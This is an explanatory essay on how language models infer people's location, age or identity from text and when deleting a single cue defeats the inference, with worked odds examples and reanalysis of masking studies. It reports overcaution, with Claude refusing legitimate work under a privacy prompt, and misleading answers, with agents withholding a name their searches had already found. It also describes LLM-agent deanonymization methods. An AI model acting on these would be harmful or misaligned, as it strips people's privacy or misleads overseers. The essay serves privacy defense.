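# Inferences that rest on one cue or one memorized fact, and when removing it works

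## The argument that removing a single cue is useless

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can infer facts about people from text those people wrote for other reasons. A model that reads a few years of someone's forum comments may infer which city she lives in, roughly what she earns, or who she is. An inference is unwanted when the model's user, its developer or the person concerned does not want the model to draw it. The obvious defense is to delete whatever gives the fact away. Several recent privacy studies suggest that this defense fails against capable models. They have good evidence for many cases, but their argument does not hold for all of them.

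Claire and Marion, two hypothetical posters on a cooking forum, would rather not reveal where they live. Claire mentions once that she lives in Lyon. Marion never names her city, but her several hundred comments contain some twenty faint hints, such as a tram line that always runs late, the hour it gets dark in June, a regional word for a bread roll, and a market that closes on Mondays. Each of these details, including "Lyon", is a cue, meaning a piece of information that raises or lowers the probability of a conclusion. If "Lyon" is removed from Claire's comments, a model has to guess where she lives. Removing the tram line from Marion's comments leaves nineteen other hints that still indicate the same city.

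*Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how people try to protect themselves from such inferences, makes much the same distinction between a city name, which text-sanitizing tools help with, and a landmark that reveals the city, with which they help much less. A similar distinction applies to identity. A direct identifier, such as a phone number, picks out a person on its own, while indirect identifiers, such as occupation and birth date, do so only in combination. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of anonymization tools, uses this distinction in its scoring. If an attacker recovers even one direct identifier from the cleaned text, the risk of re-identification is 1. Otherwise, the test uses US population statistics to estimate how many people share the recovered indirect identifiers, and counts the person as re-identified if the estimate is below five.

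Removal can happen in three places. Someone can edit the input, which is the text the model reads when it answers. A developer can delete documents from the training data before training. Or the developer can change the weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned, to remove a particular piece of knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. The right place depends on where the cue is. For Claire, editing the input is enough as long as she is obscure. If she is a known food writer who posts under her own name, and the training data included a profile of her, the model may recall Lyon from her name alone, and editing the comments will not help if her name stays in.

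This kind of knowledge is common enough to measure. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interview transcripts from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then asked models to name the person behind each one. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without web search, using only the transcripts and what was stored in their weights.

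### The aggregation thesis

Marion's case is the pattern for what one can call the aggregation thesis. In its strongest form it runs:

1. Many cues support the conclusion.
2. No single cue is necessary, so the conclusion survives the loss of any one of them.
3. Combining weak cues is a general skill, and useful work needs the same skill.
4. Therefore deleting cues fails, and suppressing the skill costs capability.

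The idea that a few ordinary details can together identify someone is older than language models. Latanya Sweeney showed around 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out about 87% of Americans, and in 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Those attacks required well-organized data and a lot of expert labor. Language models have reduced the labor needed.

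Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran the Netflix attack with off-the-shelf agents, which are models that can use tools and take several steps on their own. They drew 1,000 users from the Netflix data, took two to eight ratings from each target, blurred the scores and dates, and asked the agent which of the 1,000 records the ratings came from. With eight ratings, every method worked, including the old hand-built one. With only two, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time using plain-language instructions, against 56.0% to 60.2% for the old method. Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, with a wide spread between runs, so not every agent did better than the old method. The researchers also gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories from the logs that AOL released in 2006, after screening out histories in which users had identified themselves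 outright. The agent produced ten identities that the researchers could corroborate by hand.

The most cited recent result is in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their forum profiles, so the researchers already knew who they were. A model summarized each user's posts, direct identifiers were removed from the summary, and an agent with web search then tried to name the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and abstained on 86. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

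That is a strong result, but its meaning depends on which direct identifiers were removed. The researchers deleted personal websites, social media handles and code repositories, and replaced unique project names with generic descriptions. They kept institutions, demographics, interests, local businesses and colleagues' names, reasoning that a search for any of these finds something other than the user. They also say that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link their LinkedIn page were not trying to hide their identity. The 67% therefore shows that removing the obvious identifiers is not enough for people who reveal many other details about themselves, but it is not an estimate of the risk to an average anonymous poster.

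### How well each premise stands up

There is good evidence that cues add up. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the activity of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, reduced both to only film reviews, and tried to match them. The table gives the share of users matched correctly when the attack is tuned so that 90% of its guesses are right.

| Films that appear in both halves | Users matched correctly |
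| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 48.1% |

One shared film is almost useless as evidence, but ten together are strong evidence, as one would expect if the inference relies on many weak cues.

The claim about a general skill also has good support. Lermen and colleagues designed an attack for large sets of accounts that summarizes text, searches for similar text and ranks candidates. Companies pay for models that do these same things, so Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic that providers could detect and block the attack. Ko and colleagues found that agents can identify people without being asked to. They gave agents two small tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in common, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the shared person across the tables in 70%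 to 80% of such cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%.

Suppressing the skill can reduce capability, but in one experiment the size of the loss depended heavily on the model. Ko and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that the agent reads before the task) telling the agent to protect privacy. When the user named a target, linkage fell to 3% for Claude 4.5 and 2% for GPT-5. Claude's score for completing the task also fell, from 0.99 to 0.45, because the model began refusing legitimate work as well. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. The prompt only told the models to hold back. Removing the skill from their weights, which the experiment did not test, might reduce capability far more.

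The argument's weak point is its premise that no single cue is necessary, which neither study tested. Lermen and colleagues did switch off parts of their attack, and found for instance that letting a model reason over the top candidates raised the share of Hacker News users matched, at 99% precision, from 4.4% to 45.1%. This measures what the reasoning step contributes, but it doesn't show whether a given match depended on one remaining detail, such as the name of a colleague in a tiny research field. Testing that would require deleting the details one at a time and rerunning the attack.

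An inference supported by many cues can still fail when one is removed, so the first premise doesn't establish the thesis. Sweeney's three attributes identify people jointly, because each narrows the field further. Without the birth date, the other two narrow it only to everyone of one sex in a ZIP code, often thousands of people. For the thesis to hold, the cues have to be redundant, meaning that the remaining ones carry enough of the same information to make up for the loss. Marion's twenty hints are redundant in this sense, but the cues in another text may not be, so each text has to be checked.

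A broad version of the argument assumes, without checking, that inferences rest on many cues. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that sensitive attributes are "rarely disclosed through isolated identifiers" and that models often infer them from cues spread across a text. They call such a set of cues an evidence chain, and their anonymization method rewrites the chain while keeping what the writer meant to convey. Their claim is reasonable as a design assumption, but they give no measurement or citation for how often attributes leak in one way or the other, and their own results are mixed. When a commercial tool masked only explicit identifiers in one set of Reddit-style posts, a model's accuracy at inferring location fell from 0.593 to 0.102, while its accuracy on gender fell only from 0.890 to 0.787. Location in those posts looks a lot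 like Claire's case, and gender looks like Marion's.

The counter-claim is narrow. Not every conclusion is supported by many cues, none of them necessary. Sometimes one cue is dominant, meaning that the conclusion fails without it. In those cases the third premise can be true and make no difference, because even a model that is very good at combining cues has nothing left to combine. Most unwanted inferences may still be diffuse, with many weak cues and no necessary one. Ko and colleagues call their claims "deliberately narrow" and deny that all weak cues are dangerous, so the disagreement is with the slogan more than with the research behind it.

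The re-identification work also hints at the other pattern. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn address while asking for comments on their résumés. After the same kind of clean-up removed direct identifiers, the agent identified 9 of them, got one wrong and abstained on 26, whereas it had named two thirds of the Hacker News group. The researchers write that this is probably because many of the Reddit users otherwise discussed generic software topics and never mentioned an employer, a project or a credential. The sample is small and the two groups differ in other ways, so the comparison proves little.

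### When removal counts as a success

Saying that removal "works" needs a standard, and a drop in accuracy alone is too lenient a one. Three tests together are about right.

Accuracy should fall to the base rate, which is the accuracy of guessing without any cue. For a person's name, drawn from millions, the base rate is practically zero. For gender it may be high. On a forum where four in five writers are men, always answering "man" is right 80% of the time. The figure of 0.787 for gender is hard to interpret because Shen and colleagues report no base rate. Depending on the mix of writers, it could mean that masking barely helped or that it left the model with no useful cues. If accuracy falls but stays well above the base rate, the removal is a partial success, because the deleted cue carried some of the signal and other cues carry the rest.

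Removing a cue should leave the wanted task intact. A comment about knives still makes sense without "Lyon", but a request for a good knife shop nearby can't be answered without the city. Broad defenses often fail to preserve the task. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tried replacing patient descriptions in medical exam questions with synthetic ones generated under differential privacy, a technique that adds enough randomness to hide the influence of any single record. This gave the strongest privacy protection of the methods they compared, but the synthetic descriptions were less useful for answering the questions than no description at all.

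Finally, the result should hold against an adversary who adapts. Someone who knows that a cue is missing will try another model, search more widely or reread the text, so a removal that only stops the first attempt gives little protection. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) describes an attack that guesses a document's masked details in several different orders and pools the guesses, which recovers substantially more than a single pass. Trying several models also helps. Wen and Li took 143 transcripts that at least one attacker had already cracked, masked the named entities and ran twelve attacker configurations on each. The average configuration still succeeded on 62.0% of the transcripts, but for 85.3% of them at least one configuration succeeded. An adversary with a choice of models will have a success rate closer to the higher figure.

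Planting false details in the same transcripts reduced average accuracy more, from 75.1% to 34.2%. Yet several of the reasoning models noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept the candidate that the remaining details supported. An instruction not to identify anyone reduced the average further, to 21.6%. The final answers were misleading here, because in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Gemini 3.1 Pro never named a subject under that instruction, but it had retrieved the right person in 62% of the transcripts, and anyone with access to its search log could read the name.

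## What makes a cue dominant

"Lyon" is a dominant cue in Claire's comments, but the late tram in Marion's is not. The difference depends partly on how much evidence each cue carries and partly on how much evidence remains after its deletion, and probability theory measures both in the same unit.

### Odds and the weight of evidence

The odds of a claim are the ratio of the chance that it is true to the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If a tenth of the posters on the cooking forum live in Lyon, a model that knows this but has read nothing by a particular poster should start with odds of 1 to 9 that she lives there, which are called the prior odds.

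Each cue then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the cue if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose 7% of Lyon posters use a certain word for a bread roll, against 4% of everybody else, so the ratio is 7/4, or 1.75. If a poster uses the word, the odds that they are from Lyon rise from 1:9 to 1.75:9, a probability of about 16%.

Adding is easier than multiplying when there are many cues, so statisticians take logarithms. The logarithm of a cue's likelihood ratio is its weight of evidence, and adding this weight to the prior log-odds gives the new log-odds. I. J. Good, who was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, describes in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) how Turing used such weights in codebreaking. Turing measured them in decibans, which are tenths of a unit on the base-10 logarithmic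 scale. One deciban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, and Good thought it was roughly the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can register. The figures below use natural logarithms, so a likelihood ratio of 1.75 has a weight of 0.56, and prior odds of 1 to 9 are a log-odds of −2.20.

The weights can be added only when the cues are independent. Among people who live in Lyon, and also among people who don't, knowing one cue must not change how likely another is.

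### Four texts

Claire writes "I live in Lyon" once. The sentence isn't proof, because people joke, move house and quote each other, but we can assign it a likelihood ratio of 200. Her comments also contain five weak hints that she lives there, each with a ratio of 1.3. If the odds start at 1 to 9, the six cues together multiply them by 200 × 1.3⁵, or about 743, which brings them to about 83 to 1. Without the sentence, the five hints multiply the odds by only 3.7, which leaves a 29% probability that she lives in Lyon.

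Marion's model uses twelve of her hints, each with a ratio of 1.75. Their combined ratio is about 825, slightly more than Claire's, so the model assigns her city about as high a probability as Claire's. Deleting one hint lowers the probability from 98.9% to 98.1%. She would have to delete nine of the twelve to bring it below 50%.

Suppose Claire had posted her full street address twice, once to sell a stand mixer and once to give directions. Each mention has a ratio of 10,000 by itself, but the second adds nothing once a reader has seen the first, so their combined ratio is 10,000, not a hundred million. Deleting only one would leave that ratio unchanged, so Claire would have to delete both to lower it.

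A third poster, Sofia, has left four cues. Her profile names the city (weight 8), a caption names a square (4), and she mentions a tram line (2) and a regional word (1). Deleting the profile line removes more than half of the evidence, but the model is still 99.2% sure.

| Text | Weights of the cues | Probability with all cues | Probability without the largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claire, one plain statement | 5.30, and five of 0.26 | 98.8% | 29% |
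| Marion, twelve hints | twelve of 0.56 | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Claire, address posted twice | 9.21, and 0 for the repeat | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Sofia, four graded cues | 8, 4, 2, 1 | over 99.99% | 99.2% |

Something like Sofia's case occurs in real writing. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) pairs a model that guesses a writer's attributes with a model that rewrites the text to block the guess. On one lightly altered online comment, the guesser first relied on direct references to the writer's sex. After the rewriter removed those, the guesser inferred the sex again from subtler features of the language. After another rewrite, it could no longer infer the sex with any certainty.

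The drop in probability after a deletion is a poor measure of how much evidence the cue carried. Sofia's profile line multiplied the odds by nearly 3,000, yet deleting it lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, while deleting Claire's sentence, which multiplied the odds by 200, lowers it by seventy points. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good raises the same objection to philosophers who measure support by the change in probability. A rise from one half to three quarters is as large in percentage points as a rise from three quarters to certainty, but reaching certainty takes infinite evidence.

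People may overlook diffuse cues in their own writing because each one is weak evidence by itself. Claire can hardly miss her sentence, which is worth 23 decibans. Marion's twelve hints add up to 29 decibans, but each is worth only 2.4, which is not far above Good's limit for what intuition can register.

### Why a largest cue is not enough

Sofia's text shows that a cue can outweigh everything else in a text without being dominant. This is easy to get wrong because psychologists who study simple decision rules use a condition that sounds like dominance.

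The best-known of these rules is take-the-best. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested it on questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule ranks cues by how often each gives the right answer and checks the top one first. If that cue is whether a city has a team in the top football league, and only one of the two cities has a team, the rule picks that city and stops. If both or neither has a team, the rule moves to the next cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call the rule noncompensatory because no combination of lower-ranked cues can override the one that decided.

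A rule that weighs and adds all the cues also lets one cue decide if each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Even if every later cue points the other way, their combined weight is too small to reverse the choice made by the first cue that separates the two options. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved in 2002 that take-the-best then performs exactly as well as the weighted sum, provided that the cues take only two values and the two methods rank them in the same order.

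Sofia's weights meet this condition: 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. Removing the largest cue still fails, because the condition guarantees that this cue would outweigh all the others if they pointed the other way, but in Sofia's text they point the same way. After the deletion, their combined weight is 7, and only the prior of −2.20 counts against them.

Claire's single-statement text is the reverse case, where the full condition fails but removal works well. Her sentence outweighs the five hints together, 5.30 to 1.31, but the hints are all equal, so no hint outweighs those ranked below it. The condition also doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. If all of Sofia's weights were a tenth as large, they would still satisfy it, but their total of 1.5 would not overcome the prior, and the model would give Lyon a probability of only 33% with every cue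 in place.

Take-the-best can still give the right answer without its best cue. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives data for predicting which of two American cities has the higher rate of homelessness. For Los Angeles and New Orleans, the top-ranked cue is rent control. Los Angeles has it and New Orleans does not, so the rule correctly picks Los Angeles. Without that cue, the rule uses the vacancy rate and picks Los Angeles again. If the vacancy rate is removed too, the scarcity of public housing gives the same answer. The rule decides on one cue each time, but all three must be removed before it has to guess.

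Research often finds that one cue does nearly as well as many. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, examined 51 datasets on subjects from biology to sports. In the versions with two-valued cues, an average of 17% of the fitted weighted sums met the noncompensatory condition, and in 32 of the datasets almost none did. Yet in the median dataset, the first cue that separated a pair gave the same decision as the full sum 96% of the time. One reason is that the cues often agree. In about half of the pairs, on average, no cue contradicted another. (Şimşek calls this pattern "dominance", which is a different use of the word.) When cues agree, the best one is enough, but the next best may be enough too, so we learn little about what happens without a cue by showing that it is sufficient.

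A definition of dominance needs a condition on what remains. Call the combined weight of all the other cues the remainder, and call the log-odds at which the reader draws the conclusion the bar. A cue is dominant if

prior log-odds + remainder < bar ≤ prior log-odds + remainder + weight of the cue.

The cue must be strong enough to raise confidence in the conclusion past the reader's threshold, and the other cues must be too weak to do so without it. Removing the cue lowers accuracy all the way to the base rate only if the combined weight of the remaining cues is close to zero. Claire's remaining cues have a combined weight of 1.31, which raises the probability of Lyon from 10% to 29%. Deleting her sentence prevents a reader from being sure, but a model that guesses Lyon for posters with her five remaining hints will still be right almost three times as often as one that guesses blindly.

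### Cues that overlap

In this definition, the weight of the cue means its weight given everything else in the text. An independent cue has the same weight on its own, but cues about people are rarely independent, even when they look unrelated.

Suppose that 10% of the forum's posters live in Lyon, 10% elsewhere in France and 80% abroad. Half of the posters in France complain about the national railway, against 1% of those abroad, and the rates for complaints about the post office are the same. Within each group, the two complaints are independent. One complaint raises the probability that the writer lives in Lyon from 10% to 46%. Treating the second as independent evidence for Lyon would raise the probability to 87%. The correct figure is just under 50%, because both complaints are evidence only that the writer lives in France, where half of the posters live in Lyon. Good points out that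 adding weights usually requires both hypotheses to be simple, which means that each fixes the probabilities of the evidence by itself. "She doesn't live in Lyon" is not simple, because the probability of a complaint still depends on whether she lives elsewhere in France or abroad.

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) describes such overlaps by dividing the information that two sources give about an answer into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Suppose a poster is equally likely to live in Lyon or Lille.

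Information is unique if only one cue carries it. For example, if someone writes "I live in Lyon" next to a remark about knives, only the first statement identifies their city. Williams and Beer give the example of one variable that copies the answer and another that never varies.

Redundant information is available from either cue, as when the poster names Lyon twice. Their example is two copies of the answer.

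Synergistic information comes only from combining cues. Suppose a poster lives in either Lyon or Lille. She mentions in one comment that her sister lives in the other city, and in another that her sister lives in Lille. Neither comment alone favors either city for the poster, but together they place her in Lyon. Williams and Beer's example is exclusive-or, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so one input alone gives no clue to the result.

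In their accounting, two cues together supply the unique part of each, the redundant part and the synergistic part. Deleting one cue removes its unique part and the synergistic part, but leaves the redundant part in the text. Reading a cue in isolation measures its unique part plus the redundant part. A street address posted twice therefore looks decisive in isolation, but deleting one copy removes no information. The inference fails without the remark about the sister in Lille, even though that remark looks harmless in isolation. Each of the two remarks about the sister meets the definition of a dominant cue, so an editor can delete whichever one matters less to what the poster wanted to say.

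Real texts mix the three parts. The following example adapts one from Williams and Beer to cities. A poster is equally likely to live in Lyon, Lille or Nice. One remark reveals whether the city is Nice, and another reveals whether it is Lille. A reader with both remarks is always right. If the remark about Nice is deleted, the reader still knows whether the city is Lille but otherwise has to guess between Lyon and Nice, and so is right two times in three overall. A reader with neither remark would be right one time in three, so the deletion removes half of the gain in accuracy.

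Researchers still disagree about how to measure redundancy and synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) reports this lack of consensus and argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture the idea of redundancy. For each possible answer, their formula takes the smallest amount of information that any cue gives about it. Because it compares only amounts, two cues with nothing in common can count as redundant. Suppose a reader wants to know which of two equally likely cities a poster lives in and whether she has children, which is also equally likely either way. If one cue reveals the city and the other reveals whether she has children, the formula reports a full bit of redundancy. The dispute does not affect how much information is lost by deleting a cue. That loss is what both cues supply together minus what the remaining cue supplies, and neither quantity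 depends on how one measures redundancy.

Staab and colleagues illustrate redundancy with the comment "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". Either sentence is enough to reveal the writer's age. The second states it, and the first lets a reader calculate it: the first iPhone came out in June 2007, so if the forum's date stamp shows that the comment dates from late 2023, the writer is 25 or 26. An anonymizer that masks only one of the sentences would score about one half on the traditional measure, which counts masked passages. Staab and colleagues give it zero, because the age is still easy to infer.

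The same two passages are synergistic for a different question. Suppose the comment has no date stamp and someone wants to know when the writer posted it. Neither passage helps much alone, but together they place it between mid-2022 and mid-2024. Redundancy, and so dominance, has to be judged separately for each conclusion.

### Dominance depends on the reader

A reader can work out the commenter's age from the iPhone reference only if they know the release date. For other readers, "Now I am 25" is the only usable cue, so deleting it is enough to hide the age. Whether the comment has one dominant cue or several redundant ones therefore depends on what the reader knows.

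Staab and colleagues also quote a comment whose writer found the "left shark thing" hilarious and had walked there to see it live after final exams. The comment names no place, so a tool that looks for place names finds nothing to mask. Anyone who remembers that the shark danced in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, in Glendale, can infer where the writer lived. Good's notation allows for such remembered facts because his probabilities are conditional on background information, which he usually takes for granted and leaves out of the formulas. His example is that having guns fired at you is bad for your health. For a language model, the background information is whatever it retained from training.

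How a reader combines cues also matters. Gigerenzer and Goldstein warn that a measure of redundancy means little unless we know what procedure uses the cues. Take-the-best stops at the first cue that separates two cities, so overlap among the cues it never looks at doesn't affect it, whereas a method such as multiple regression weighs all the cues at once and has to account for all their overlap. Similarly, a model that answers "25" may have read only the explicit statement of age, so we can't tell from that answer whether it could have done the sum.

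A removal that worked against a weaker model may therefore fail against a stronger one. With the sentence about Lyon removed from Claire's comments, the weaker model assigns each of the five remaining hints a ratio of 1.3 and ends at 29%. A model that has more knowledge of the region might correctly treat the hints as more distinctive and assign each a ratio of 2. Five such hints multiply the odds by 32, which gives a probability of 78%, and models do differ this much on the same masked text.

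A hint that is equally common in Lyon and everywhere else has a true ratio of 1, so even a very skilled model can't use it as evidence. If a removal works because the remaining text contains almost no information about the city, it should also work against later models. If it works only because the current model fails to use information that is still there, it may stop working with the next release.

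The prior also depends on what the reader knows. Good notes that an accused person's initial probability of guilt is much smaller if the jury regards him as a random person in the world than if it knows that he lives in the town where the crime took place. On a forum for cooks in the Lyon area, where half the members live in the city, Claire's five hints alone would take a reader to 79%, so her sentence would not be dominant at a bar of one half. On a worldwide forum where one member in ten thousand lives in Lyon, all six cues together reach only 7%, so the sentence is not dominant there either. It is dominant only in a middle range of priors, where the other cues fall short of the bar and adding the sentence carries the reader past it. An editor can sometimes change the prior as well, for instance by moving a comment out of a regional forum.

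### A borderline case

Ines names a bakery that has one branch in Lyon and a few elsewhere, a cue with a likelihood ratio of 60. She also gives three hints with a ratio of 2 each. From prior odds of 1 to 9, all four cues together give a 98.2% probability for Lyon. The three hints alone give 47%.

An advertiser who pays only for locations that are at least 90% certain can no longer use Ines's location once the bakery is removed, so the bakery is a dominant cue for that advertiser. It is not dominant for a stalker who goes with the likeliest city. Without the bakery, Lyon has a 47% probability, which still makes it the best guess unless nearly all of the remaining probability is on one other city, and the stalker can check it with little effort.

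With the bakery removed, the model still reaches 47%, so the removal barely succeeds if the bar is one half. If the model extracts a ratio of 2.2 from each hint instead of 2, it reaches 54%, and few people could judge a hint's ratio to within a tenth. The removal falls well short of full success at either figure, since even 47% is nearly five times the base rate. It is safer to treat the bakery as one strong cue among several, and to address the three hints as well before publishing anything.

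## A single explicit mention in a text

Claire, Ines and the other posters are invented, and so are the ratios given to their cues. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, came closest to testing the same thing on real comments. They graded facts about Reddit users by how openly the users had revealed them, masked the comments with a commercial tool, and measured how often a language model could still guess each fact. Masking protected users poorly for most of the grades, which is how the researchers presented the results overall, but it eliminated about half of the model's correct guesses about facts that users had stated outright.

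### Grading the inferences

The researchers sampled 520 public Reddit profiles at random from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as city forums and career-advice forums. The profiles contain 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two of the researchers spent about 112 working hours between them reading the comments and noting, wherever they could, the writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, income, education and relationship status. They graded each of the resulting 1,184 labels from 1 to 5 for how hard it was to infer.

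| Grade | What the reader had to do | Example from the guidelines | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read a plain statement | "I am 19 years old" | 311 |
| 2 | Draw an obvious conclusion | Someone expecting a second child with "my wife" is married | 561 |
| 3 | Think a little further, or recognize a famous landmark | Someone who finished high school five years ago is 20 to 23 | 223 |
| 4 | Look up a detail online | A place to eat ice cream turns out to be in Guelph, Ontario | 66 |
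| 5 | Look up details and combine them | A street corner fits Portland once the date of a cannabis law is considered | 23 |

About a quarter of the labels were plain statements, and three quarters were grade 1 or 2. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, quoted earlier from Shen and colleagues, that people rarely disclose sensitive attributes through isolated identifiers. The sample somewhat overstates the share, because the researchers chose revealing forums and could label only what they could infer.

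GPT-4, the strongest of the nine models tested, read all of a user's comments at once and gave its three best guesses for each fact. Unlike the human readers, it could not search the web or see which forum a comment came from. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the readers considered at least "quite certain". The researchers also gave several models the openings of 720 longer comments and asked the models to complete them from memory. The models reproduced only a few common items, such as well-known jokes and web addresses, so GPT-4 was probably not recalling the posts.

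### Accuracy before and after masking

For the masking test, the researchers used Azure Language Service, a Microsoft product that performs named-entity recognition. Such tools find passages in a text that belong to a fixed list of types, such as people, places, organizations, events, dates and amounts. The researchers set the tool to mask anything it recognized with a certainty above 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. This included words for kinds of people, such as "husband". They replaced each masked character with an asterisk, told GPT-4 that the asterisks stood for removed details, and asked it to guess again. The test covered only location, age, occupation, place of birth and income, because the tool did not support all eight attributes.

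The researchers report only percentages for each grade. The label counts in the next table are reconstructed from counts in their appendix and fit all ten percentages.

| Grade | Labels | Correct before masking | Correct after masking | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.7 |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
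| 5 | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |

GPT-4 got 410 labels right before masking and 274 after, a net loss of 136. Plain statements make up 37% of the labels but account for 77 of that loss, or 57%.

Grade 1 fell furthest because the cue in a plain statement is usually a name or a number, which an entity tool detects. If the tool masks "19" or "Lyon", the statement no longer reveals the fact.

The large drop for grade 4 is less expected, since people found these inferences hard. They had to look something up, such as a local drink or event, whereas GPT-4 had often learned the answer in training. Staab and colleagues think this is why GPT-4 did better on grade 4 than on grade 3 before masking. But an entity tool masks the name of a local event, and without the name there is nothing to look up. An inference can therefore be hard for people and still depend on one phrase that a tool can delete.

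Grade 3 inferences more often depend on ordinary words. One of the researchers' sample comments for that grade is a complaint in Singaporean English. Its slang, sentence particles and reference to hawker centers all indicate Singapore. An entity tool finds little to mask in such a comment, and masking that leaves the rest of the dialect in place.

### What the grades leave out

The grades measure how hard the inference was for a person, which depends on the easiest cue in the text. They don't measure how many other cues supported the same conclusion, so we can't assume that grade 1 means one dominant cue and grade 5 means many weak ones.

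Two of the sample comments illustrate the difference. Both are about saving money on public transport, mention Stanley Park, which is in Vancouver, and have Vancouver as their label. The researchers gave grade 2 to the one that also refers to "the western capital of canada", and grade 4 to the other, which is nearly the same comment without that phrase. Deleting the phrase from the first comment therefore leaves something close to the second, which a model that knows the park can still place. A comment that states the location plainly can also contain other clues to it, and its grade would still be 1.

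The grades also differ in which facts they contain. Occupation makes up 43 of the 187 labels in grade 1 but 4 of the 95 in grade 3, while location makes up 31 of the 38 in grade 4. If writers tend to mention their job once and reveal their location in many small ways, part of the difference between grades is a difference between jobs and places. A second reader checked the facts, but not the grades, in about a quarter of the dataset. Where both readers were fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels.

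Grade 5 has too few labels to interpret. Accuracy fell from 69.2% to 61.5% of 13 labels, or from nine correct to eight, so the apparent resistance of the hardest inferences to masking depends on a handful of cases. The grade 4 result is more reliable, with a net loss of 12 correct labels out of 38, but this sample is also small, and the true accuracy after masking could be about 16 points higher or lower.

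Grade 1 has enough labels, but its result is mixed. After masking, GPT-4 still guessed 82 of the 187 stated facts correctly (43.9%). This is the lowest accuracy of any grade, even below that for facts the writer had only hinted at, which would make sense if people who state a fact outright often leave few other cues to it. But it is still far from zero, and it may also be far from the base rate, which the researchers do not report.

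Some of the 82 are probably lucky or easy guesses. The researchers counted an exact age as right if it was within five years of the truth, and income had only five brackets. This explanation works less well for location, because a blind guess at a city almost always fails. Across all grades, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Shen and colleagues found a much larger drop on other posts, so the share of locations still guessed correctly depends heavily on the texts.

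### Rewriting the text until the guess fails

In 2024, Staab and colleagues tested a stronger form of removal that pairs a guessing model with a rewriting model. In each round, the guesser reads the current version and explains its guesses, and the rewriter then changes the passages that the guesser relied on. The process ends when the guesser can no longer infer anything, or after a set number of rounds. In one case, it took two rounds to hide the writer's sex.

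They tested this on 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles with all eight attributes, so the results are not directly comparable with the results by grade. A separate GPT-4 attacker guessed 86.7% of the labels correctly from the original text, 66.3% after Azure had masked it, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4. The rewritten text also scored higher than the masked text on a combined measure of readability and closeness to the original, although GPT-4, which did the rewriting, also supplied part of that score.

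Much of the improvement came from showing the rewriter which cues the guesser had used. When GPT-4 anonymized the text repeatedly without seeing any guesses, the guesser was right more often after five rounds than after two rounds in which GPT-4 saw them. After five rounds of each method, the gap was about ten points. The published version, *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2025), extends the comparison to 13 models and adds a small human study, in which people consistently preferred texts anonymized by language models.

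The results for location depend on how precise the location is. The researchers separated labels that named a city, a state or a country.

| Text given to the attacker | City | State | Country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masked by Azure | 24.6% | 14% | 59% |
| One round of rewriting | 6.8% | 9% | 62% |
| Two rounds | 4% | 0% | 46% |
| Three rounds | 1.3% | 0% | 46% |

For cities, three rounds of rewriting bring the attacker close to blind guessing. A few specific references usually reveal a city, and the rewriter can find them and make them vaguer. Spelling, sports, prices and school systems can all indicate a country, and may come up anywhere in a text. The base rate is also much higher for countries, because many Reddit users are American and an attacker who learns nothing from the text will often be right by answering "United States". Without knowing the exact base rate, we can't tell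 how much of the 46% comes from cues that the rewriter left behind.

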